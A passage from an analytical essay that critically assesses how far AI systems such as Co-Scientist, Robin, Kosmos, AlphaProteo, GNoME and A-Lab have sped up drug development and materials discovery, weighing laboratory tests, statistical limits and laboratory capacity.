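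A better surrogate would save the most time. In the rentosertib trial, patients whose blood levels of a collagen-related protein fell more tended to gain more lung capacity. *AI Meets IPF* suggests that this protein might help predict who will respond. The protein could be useful for choosing doses, but the evidence links it only to lung capacity, which is itself a surrogate, in 71 people. To validate it, researchers would need many trials of different drugs in which the effect on the protein predicted the effect on hospital stays or survival. Blood pressure passed such a test as a surrogate for strokes after decades of trials. Few drugs have worked in IPF, so researchers have little to validate a surrogate against.

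Even shortening a trial by using lung capacity at three months, which doctors already measure, saves less than it seems to. Spagnolo and Maher note that a three-month trial would need about twice as many patients as a twelve-month one, and might miss benefits that fade and harms that appear later.

Adaptive trials change as results come in, for example by dropping a treatment that isn't working. Spagnolo and Maher describe one kind, the platform trial, which tests several treatments at once under a single protocol. One such trial, REMAP-CAP, identified both effective and ineffective treatments for patients with Covid-19 pneumonia. Sharing a placebo group also reduces the number of patients needed. Four separate trials, each with 160 people on a drug and 160 on placebo, need 1,280 people, but one trial of the same four drugs with a shared placebo group needs 800. Each patient still has to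 be followed for as long as the disease takes to change, which was weeks for Covid and is about a year for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF).

A third proposal is to replace some placebo patients with simulated patients or records of earlier ones. Spagnolo and Maher report a test in which researchers tried to reproduce the placebo group of a finished IPF trial. Placebo patients from older trials matched it closely, but patients from a registry and from hospital records didn't. One likely reason is that most of the registry and hospital patients were taking newer drugs, which the trial had excluded.

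Simulation can also make an ordinary trial smaller. The company Unlearn.AI trains a model on past trial participants to forecast how each new patient would do on placebo, and statisticians adjust the results for that forecast. If the correlation between the forecasts and the real outcomes is r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many patients, or 25% fewer when r is 0.5. The European Medicines Agency accepted this method in 2022. Because the trial still has a randomised placebo group, poor forecasts don't bias the result, though they reduce the number of patients needed by less.

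Simulating how patients would respond to the new drug itself is much harder. For a new target such as TNIK, no one has data on patients who took a similar drug, so the simulation has to assume how blocking the enzyme affects the disease, which is what the trial is meant to test.

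## AI-proposed hypotheses tested in the laboratory

A laboratory can often run a first test of an idea on cells within weeks, whereas a clinical trial takes years. Several groups have now run such laboratory tests on hypotheses that AI systems proposed. Most of the published tests supported the hypotheses, but they covered very few of them, and people usually chose which ones to test.

### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks ideas

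Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, such as which experiments the laboratory can do. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. A reflection agent reviews the hypotheses as a journal referee would. It discards those with obvious flaws, compares the rest with published papers, and breaks each one into assumptions that it assesses separately.

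A ranking agent then runs a tournament. It compares two hypotheses at a time, with a longer simulated debate for the leading ones, and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do. It starts at 1,200, rises with each win and falls with each loss. The gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ [1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>) ÷ 400</sup>]

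A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. An evolution agent rewrites and combines the winning hypotheses, another agent adds advice about recurring faults to all the agents' instructions, and the cycle repeats.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced late in a run had higher ratings than its early ones. But Gemini also judged the matches that determined the ratings, so the later hypotheses may only be better at winning matches judged by Gemini. There is little evidence from human experts. For 11 goals, the biologists who had set them ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 rankings, chance could easily produce a larger difference.

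### A result the laboratory already had

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell packed with DNA, called a capsid, and a tail that grips a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. Some stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes live as parasites on phages. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), build their own capsids but have to take their tails from phages. They matter to medicine because they can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

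José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London wanted to know how identical chromosomal islands had reached different species of bacteria. They and their colleagues report in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage inducible chromosomal island mobilization* that the islands' capsids leave the cell without tails and pick up tails from various phages outside it. A capsid with a different tail can deliver its DNA to a different species.

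In 2024, before publishing this finding, Penadés and his colleagues put the question to Co-Scientist. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that the islands use tails from diverse phages to widen their range of hosts. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google confirmed that it didn't.

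The main objection is that the same group had already published much of the answer. The references included a paper by Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023) whose title describes the islands as a family that "only steals bacteriophage tails". Biologists also knew that the islands occurred in many species and that tails help determine the host. The remaining step was to suppose that an island could use tails from phages other than those infecting its own cell. Penadés has said that all the pieces were in print and that the system put them together. His team had at first assumed that the islands were limited to phages in the same cell, and the system may have succeeded partly because it did not account for that apparent limit.

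The objection is right that the idea wasn't wholly new, but putting the pieces together was still useful, since specialists who had written some of those papers hadn't done it at first. The common comparison of two days with a decade is misleading. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) dates the laboratory's work from 2015 to 2024, which includes the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true. Co-Scientist did none of those experiments. If Penadés had received the idea in 2015, he would have saved some time but would still have had to test it.

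The team had a good reason to use a solved problem. As Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, validating a new AI hypothesis can take decades, whereas they could compare this one with a known answer immediately. The match shows that Co-Scientist can produce a correct, unpublished hypothesis at least once, on a question chosen because it had an interesting answer. The evidence for the mechanism itself still comes only from the experiments. The people who prepared the question also knew the answer, so their introduction may have unintentionally pointed towards it.

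A blind test with one question can't give a success rate. CASP, the contest for predicting protein structures, uses about 80 targets per round. A comparable test of hypotheses would need dozens of unpublished findings from different laboratories. It should include cases in which the most plausible hypothesis turned out to be wrong, because otherwise a system that always proposes the most plausible hypothesis would do well.

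### Liver scarring

In liver fibrosis, scar tissue builds up after long-term damage from causes such as alcohol or viral infection. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without changing their sequence. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein that make or read such changes. Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two others for comparison. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report the tests in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*.

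The team grew human stem cells into tiny clusters containing several types of liver cell. They had engineered the cells to glow when they made collagen, the main material of scars. On day 13 they added TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring, alone or with a drug. They measured the glow with a microscope over the following days and stained the cell nuclei to check whether the drug was killing cells.

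Clusters without TGFβ showed what healthy tissue looked like, and clusters with TGFβ alone showed the full scarring. As positive controls, the team used three drugs that had prevented scarring in its earlier work, and all three worked again.

| Target | Who chose it | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | Less scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | Less scarring with all three |
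| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No benefit, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |

Google DeepMind presents this as two successes out of three for the system and none out of two for the expert, Peltz. The assay was careful, but the comparison is far too small to show that the system chooses better targets. If exactly two of the five targets work and the targets are divided at random, both will be among the system's three in 3 cases out of 10. Even if all three of the system's targets had worked and neither of Peltz's had, the probability of that split by chance would have been 1 in 10, so no result could have reached the usual 5% threshold. One scientist's two picks also can't represent what experts in general would choose.

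The results for the drugs themselves are stronger, but they aren't close to establishing a treatment. The team added each drug together with TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether the drug prevents scarring, while most patients need one that reverses existing scars. The clusters also contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Their absence could have made Peltz's choices look worse than they are, since drugs against EZH2 had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models.

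Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, wasn't entirely new to the field either, as it had reduced liver scarring in rodents. Peltz told PsyPost that among more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, he found only two that tested the drug directly. As with the phage tails, the system had found a promising idea that most specialists had overlooked.

### Leukaemia drugs

Google's team also asked Co-Scientist to find new uses for existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells.

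The team measured each drug's IC<sub>50</sub>, the concentration that halves growth. A useful cancer drug should have a much lower IC<sub>50</sub> in cancer cells than in other cells.

| Cell line | IC<sub>50</sub> of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemic control) | 180 |

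Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a was 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control cells, needing about five and ten times as much of the drug. The KG-1a result could mean that KIRA6 works against one subtype, as they suggest, or it could be a peculiarity of those cells. Testing more lines of the same subtype would help to settle this.

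Success in a dish is also weak evidence that a drug will help patients. Binimetinib, one of the first three successes, stopped most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations, but it had already shown little benefit in a phase 2 trial in patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist suggested trying it earlier in the disease, which only another trial could test.

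### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that suggests experiments and analyses their results. The developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells swallows and digests their waste. In this disease, waste builds up and cells in the layer die. Robin proposed looking for a drug that makes these cells swallow more waste.

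People at FutureHouse ran the experiments on cultured human cells. They used a flow cytometer, which measures the fluorescence of individual cells, to see how much each cell had taken up. Robin analysed the data and picked out a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma, and this also increased uptake. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on. One was ABCA1, which makes a pump that removes fats from cells and might be a drug target.

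Human analysts who worked on the same raw data confirmed Robin's conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International. This check shows that the analysis was sound, but it isn't a replication. In their 2025 preprint, Robin's developers called ripasudil a novel treatment for the disease. That claim was too strong, because uptake by cells in a dish is a surrogate for keeping one's sight, and nobody has shown that raising it slows the disease. Nature Asia (2026) reports that when the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, the developers noted that such treatments still needed preclinical and clinical testing.

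Kosmos, a later system from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, reading papers and writing code, then writes a report. Its developers, Mitchener and colleagues (2025), had scientists check 102 statements from its reports. The scientists repeated the analysis to check statements about data and consulted published papers to check statements about the literature. The reports also include synthesis statements, which combine several findings into an interpretation.

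| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

The usually quoted overall accuracy of 79.4% depends on the mix of statement types. A new hypothesis is a synthesis, the type on which Kosmos was least accurate. With only 19 such statements, the true accuracy rate for syntheses could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. A synthesis counted as accurate if a scientist found it well supported by the available evidence, so an experiment might still refute it.

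The developers also presented seven discoveries. In three of them, Kosmos independently reached results that human researchers had already obtained. These rediscoveries have the same limits as the one about phage tails.

### Proteins designed to bind

AI systems also design new proteins to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported laboratory tests of AlphaProteo, its protein-design system, on eight targets. The share of designs that bound ranged from 9% to 88% across seven of the targets, and no design bound to the eighth.

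Binding is one of the quickest and clearest things to test in biology. In one common method, a technician fixes the target to a surface and washes the new protein over it, and a sensor detects any protein that sticks. The strength of binding is the dissociation constant, K<sub>D</sub>, which is the concentration at which half the target molecules have a protein attached:

share of target occupied = C ÷ (C + K<sub>D</sub>)

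Here C is the concentration of the new protein. If K<sub>D</sub> is 10 nanomolar, the protein occupies half the target at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. If K<sub>D</sub> is 1,000 nanomolar, it occupies only 1% at that concentration and would need 1,000 nanomolar to occupy half. A weak binder can therefore pass a test at a high concentration but be useless at the doses a patient could take.

When few designs work, false positives can make up a large share of the positive results. Suppose 110 of 1,000 designs test positive and the assay detects every real binder. If the assay gives a false signal for 1% of the non-binders, about 9 of the 110 are false positives. If the rate is 5%, about 47 are. Laboratories can reduce this problem cheaply by repeating the test on the positives and by checking that the proteins don't also stick to an unrelated target.

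A real binder may still attach to the wrong part of its target, or attach without changing what the target does. It may also stick to other proteins in the body, break down in the blood or provoke an immune reaction. Each of these problems needs its own test, and the later tests have to be done in animals and then in patients.

Success rates depend heavily on the target, so they can show which of two systems is better only if both worked on the same targets. If a general-purpose model uses specialised ones to help write the sequences or choose the candidates, the rate measures the combination. But rates like AlphaProteo's have an advantage over most of the results above because they include the failures.

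### Judging ideas before anyone carries them out

Laboratories can't test every hypothesis, so someone has to predict which ones are worth testing. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford studied how well experts do this. In 2024 they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text, to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing which came from people and which from an AI system. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones.

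In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from an AI or a person to carry out. Each project took more than 100 hours and ended in a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Compared with the ratings before the projects were carried out, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

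The random assignment rules out the explanation that better researchers chose the human ideas. The most likely explanation is that an AI-written proposal can sound convincing but have weaknesses that appear only when someone runs the experiments. The study is small, and because it covers one field and its ideas came from a 2024 model, it can't show how large the gap is for current systems or in biology.

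In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the question addressed by each of 121,640 recent preprints. They gave the questions, without the preprints' hypotheses, to 26 language models, then invited the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate some of the models' suggestions. The 6,749 scientists who gave usable answers preferred ideas that resembled their own, and considered these more likely to be true but less novel. They also gave more weight to whether an idea was probably true than to whether it was new.

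People rarely propose null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect on that disease", and the models proposed them even less often than the human authors did. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the published literature, which contains few null results. If so, models trained on published successes will tend to predict more successes.

These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested the ideas. An author who has just published one explanation may also underrate a rival. But the study gives some reason to doubt systems that rank their own hypotheses. When Bao and colleagues asked language models to rate the same ideas, the correlation with the experts' ratings never exceeded 0.35. Existing automated methods did about as well as chance at judging which of two ideas was more novel. Human referees don't agree closely either. They preferred the same paper in only 61% of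 comparisons in a separate set of conference reviews. Co-Scientist's long debates may work better than the simple ratings in this study, but Google's team has tested too few hypotheses to show that highly rated ones succeed more often.

### Successes without a denominator

In the leukaemia work, Co-Scientist ranked the drugs and oncologists chose which of the top 30 to test, so the three successes out of five depended on both the ranking and the oncologists' choices. Many drugs slow the growth of cells in a dish, and no low-ranked drugs were tested for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

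A better experiment would test a random sample of high-ranked drugs alongside a random sample of low-ranked ones, without telling the laboratory which was which. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second work, about 80 drugs in each group would give 80% power to detect the difference. That is a lot for an animal study but manageable for a cell assay.

Unpublished tests are a larger source of uncertainty. Suppose that targets chosen by AI systems and by experts both work 30% of the time. There is then about an 11% chance that at least two of the system's three targets work and neither of the expert's two does. If ten laboratories run this comparison, there is about a 67% chance that at least one gets such a result. A laboratory that does has an exciting paper to publish, while the others have little reason to write up their results. There is no evidence that this happened with the liver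 study, but to rule it out, readers would need to know about every laboratory that tried such a comparison.

AI systems also perform worse when failed experiments go unreported. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations, because the system may propose something that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model's suggestions for new attempts worked more often than those of experienced chemists.

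Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry in which researchers would preregister every AI-generated hypothesis. This would provide the missing total against which to measure successes, but the registry would soon fill with ideas that nobody intends to test. Registering only the hypotheses that a laboratory is about to test would be more practical. Each entry would include the system's ranking, the reason for choosing the hypothesis and the result that would count as a failure. Funders could insist on this. Google DeepMind already pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that they develop with Co-Scientist, and it could require them to publish every result.

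## Predicted materials and the limits of laboratory capacity

Laboratories have tested only a handful of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. The gap between predictions and tests is far wider in materials science, where computers have predicted hundreds of thousands of crystals that nobody has tried to make.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

A crystalline compound is stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. Suppose the elements A and B form two known compounds, A<sub>3</sub>B and AB<sub>3</sub>, with energies of −1.0 and −0.8 electronvolts per atom relative to the pure elements. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and has an energy of −0.9. A proposed compound AB with an energy of −0.95 would be stable, while one at −0.85 should break up into the mixture. Chemists call the lowest energy available at each composition the convex hull, and a stable compound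 lies on it.

Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of a crystal's electrons. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a set of neural networks that Google DeepMind trained to estimate the energies faster. The team generated candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the networks to select promising ones. It then ran DFT on the selected candidates and trained the networks on the results. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80%.

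GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When the team also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained on the convex hull. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

The 80% measures agreement with a calculation, since GNoME's developers made none of the crystals for the paper. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them. That is about 0.2% of the 381,000, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The count of 736 also leaves out any crystals that chemists tried and failed to make.

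Cheetham and Seshadri looked for compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any (*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, 2024). More than 18,000 entries in the database contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute quantities. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the database. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. With such a small sample, the true share of entries that match a known structure could be as low as about 70%, and a compound with a known structure but different elements can still be new. They accept that the predicted compositions are mostly credible and that the approach is sound.

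Their most serious objection concerns disorder. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO<sub>2</sub>, puts terbium and samarium atoms on separate sites in the crystal. The two elements have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real sample they would almost certainly mix at random, and the result would be a variant of a known structure. DFT misses this because it normally describes a crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, randomness itself makes a mixture more stable. For two elements in equal amounts at 1,000 °C (1,273 K), the gain is

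kT ln 2 = 0.0000862 × 1,273 × 0.693 ≈ 0.076 electronvolts per mixed atom

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The atoms will mix unless keeping them in order saves more energy than this.

*AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) estimates that 80–84% of GNoME's compounds would be disordered in this way, compared with 25–31% in the Materials Project, an older public database. GNoME has more compounds of four or five elements, which are more prone to disorder, but even among three-element compounds the estimate was 59–65%, compared with 35–39% for the Alexandria database. These figures are themselves predictions. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) also suggests that many GNoME compounds would be disordered. Of the 45,195 GNoME structures that its model classed as possible to make, 86% contained at least two metals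 similar enough in size to mix.

### A-Lab's robots and their X-ray readings

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published on the same day as the GNoME paper, describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tries to make predicted compounds. Software trained on about 33,000 published recipes proposes up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and scan it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target compound makes up less than half of the product, another program chooses new starting powders, avoiding those whose reactions stalled at an unwanted intermediate compound.

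A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days. The original version of the paper claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets.

The claim depended on the X-ray scans. The layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, so a powder produces a pattern of peaks. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. Another program then adjusted models of the crystals until their calculated pattern fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

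Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that they counted as full successes.

| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
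| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

For Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, the predicted structure has magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which should produce an extra peak at about 21°. The peak is missing. The pattern instead fits magnesium oxide in which nickel has randomly replaced a quarter of the magnesium, a kind of mixture that chemists have studied for years. The width of the repeating unit in such a mixture lies between those of the two pure oxides, in proportion to their shares:

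0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.1718 ≈ 4.203 Å

This is also the width given in A-Lab's own file.

Five other products were related to Naples yellow, an ancient pigment. The prediction for one of them puts tin and antimony on separate sites. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and even an expert couldn't have confirmed the predicted order from the X-ray scan.

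Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. But a later automatic search, described in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, took seconds to find close geometric matches in a database of known crystals for all 43 compounds that A-Lab had reported as full or partial successes. These matches show which claims of novelty need a closer look, though a match with different elements doesn't prove that a compound was already known.

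Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a correction to the paper (*Author Correction*, 2026). They explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been included in the training data by mistake, which left 36 successes from 57 targets.

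The critics were right about novelty, and the A-Lab team effectively conceded this in its correction. The two sides still count successes differently, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success in the corrected paper. By that standard A-Lab did well for a robot working mostly alone, but its results are poor evidence that the predicted ordered crystals exist.

A-Lab automated both the experiments and the judgement of whether they had worked, and the judgement was the weaker part. A chemist who may have made a new compound should first check whether known compounds explain the diffraction pattern. A-Lab's software instead estimated how much of the target was present, and the result determined what the robots did next. The laboratory stopped working on a target once the software reported a yield above 50%, so a false positive also ended the experiments that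 might have revealed the error. More robots would have produced such errors faster. One remedy is to mix in samples that people have already identified, including known disordered compounds, and count how often the software misidentifies them.

### How many true ideas a laboratory can find

Even if every reading is correct, a laboratory can test only a limited number of ideas. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and a laboratory can test 200 a year with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. Testing them all would take 50 years. If the laboratory picks 200 at random, on average it will test about two true hypotheses and detect 1.6 of them, and the 198 false ones will produce 9.9 false positives.

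| How the laboratory picks 200 hypotheses | True ones tested | True findings | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from 10,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| At random from 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| By a good ranking of 10,000 | 20 | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| By the same ranking of 100,000 | 44 | 35 | 8 | 82% |

Having a hundred times as many hypotheses makes no difference if the laboratory still chooses which ones to test at random. If a ranking raises the share of tested hypotheses that are true to 10%, the laboratory gets ten times as many true findings. To find as many by random choice, it would need to run 2,000 tests a year and would also get 99 false positives. With the ranking, it could retest all 25 positives using an eighth of the next year's capacity. About 13 true findings and fewer than one false positive would pass the second test.

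The last row shows that a larger pool does help once the ranking is informative, because the best 200 of 100,000 are better than the best 200 of 10,000. That row assumes that the scores of true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, and that the ranking is as reliable at the very top as elsewhere. The second assumption often fails, because a larger pool also contains more hypotheses that score well only because of scoring errors. GNoME, for example, selected crystals for low calculated energy, and a calculation that ignores disorder makes ordered crystals look more stable than they are. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between calculated stability and success among A-Lab's targets, though all the targets were stable or nearly so.

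### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman calculates how much time a research project would save if one part of it became instant. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses takes 5% of a project's time, doing both instantly gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 5%. A four-year project would finish about two and a half months early. The rest of the time goes on winning grants, getting approvals, breeding mice, growing cells and repeating failed experiments.

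The 5% is an illustration, and AI can speed up more than ideas. In the cancer replication project, a replication took 197 weeks on average, and 90 of those were laboratory work. If everything else had been instant, the average replication would have been about 2.2 times as fast. The law also applies only if the project stays the same. A better hypothesis can save a laboratory from spending four years on a wrong one, and the formula doesn't include that gain. Blekhman is right about how long a project takes, but the table above is a better guide to how much a laboratory discovers.

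His example of a real speed-up is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Capable did this mainly by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

### Automated laboratories

Companies and governments are now paying for more laboratory capacity. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that in December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million automated system built by the company Ginkgo Bioworks at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated facilities, and Britain already has an £81 million centre for materials. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo and the start-up Lila Sciences are investing in their own automated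 laboratories.

Published throughput varies widely, mostly because an "experiment" can be anything from baking a powder to photographing cells. The figure for solar cells comes from *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field.

| Laboratory | One experiment | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Making and scanning a powder | 353 in 17 days, or about 21 a day |
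| AMANDA (LineOne) | Making and measuring a thin-film device, such as a solar cell | About 216 per workday (estimate) |
| Ginkgo with an OpenAI agent | A reaction that makes protein without living cells | More than 36,000 over several rounds |
| Recursion | Treating and photographing cells in one well of a plate | Up to 2.2 million a week |

The Ginkgo work cut the cost of making protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. This was a good use of automation because the robots could measure the goal directly. The value of Recursion's capacity is harder to judge. If it tested 2.2 million ineffective treatments in a week at a 5% significance threshold, it would get about 110,000 false positives. A cell's appearance is also only a proxy for a patient's health, as Recursion's failed drug REC-994 showed.

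These laboratories still need people. When a rack jams at A-Lab overnight, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed. The Pacific Northwest laboratory has built AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the system still needs an expert involved.

Automation increases the number of tests more easily than it shortens each one. If cells take two weeks to respond to a drug, a robot can treat thousands of dishes at once, but the laboratory can run only 26 rounds a year if each is planned from the results of the last. Chemical reactions can also be slow, and this explained 11 of A-Lab's 17 clear failures. When people reground two of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, both target materials formed. Longer heating would probably make others succeed, but it would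 occupy the furnaces for longer, leaving time for fewer experiments.

Some tests take even longer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a drought-resistant crop needs at least one growing season in the field. Treatments for chronic diseases need years of follow-up. Clinical trials also depend on volunteers, and if AI leads to treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

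### Deciding what to test

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose that AI agents should weigh the cost of a test against what it might reveal. Ideas should go through cheap computer checks and small studies before anyone pays for a large one. They also want markets in which people and AI agents trade data and laboratory time. Staged testing is sensible and already used in drug trials. A market is riskier, because it would favour questions whose answers someone can sell. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and call for rules and funding to protect research for the public good.

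In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) suggests choosing the candidate and the test together, according to value, reliability and cost. For example, the developers of BindCraft, a program that designs proteins, found many false positives when they used AlphaFold 3 to screen designs. A laboratory that knows which designs a predictor tends to get wrong can save its most reliable tests for them.

Any ranking can also make the same error about every candidate. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) therefore recommends reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind a whole programme.

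Testing randomly chosen rejects would rarely achieve this. A filter that passed 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 720 of the 9,900 false ones would raise the share of true hypotheses from 1% to 10%. The 9,200 rejects would then include only 20 true hypotheses, and 20 random tests would have about a 4% chance of including one of them. Testing an assumption directly is much more informative. For GNoME, a laboratory could make a few compounds containing pairs of similar metals and use a method that can distinguish the two metals to check whether they sit on separate sites. A clear result could change the ranking of thousands of entries.

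### Simulation as a filter

The case for replacing experiments with simulation is strongest where the physics is well understood and the calculation takes far fewer resources than the test. DFT meets both conditions fairly well. GNoME screened more than a billion candidates, far more than chemists could ever make, and even a rough calculation can rule out most of the hopeless ones. DeBardeleben argues that this makes the remaining laboratory time more valuable, since facilities can use it to test better candidates.

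A simulation can't reveal an effect that it leaves out, and a better simulation may leave out the same effect. DFT relies on an approximate formula, called a functional, for part of the electrons' energy. Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of their results with a more accurate functional, and 84% of the two- and three-element crystals remained stable. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) found that the choice of functional changed the verdict for 13.0% of GNoME's materials and 14.9% of those in the Materials Project, although GNoME's did slightly worse when compared with chemically similar ones. These results are reassuring about the functional, but the calculations with both functionals describe an ordered crystal at absolute zero, so their agreement is no evidence that the atoms will stay in order in a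 furnace.

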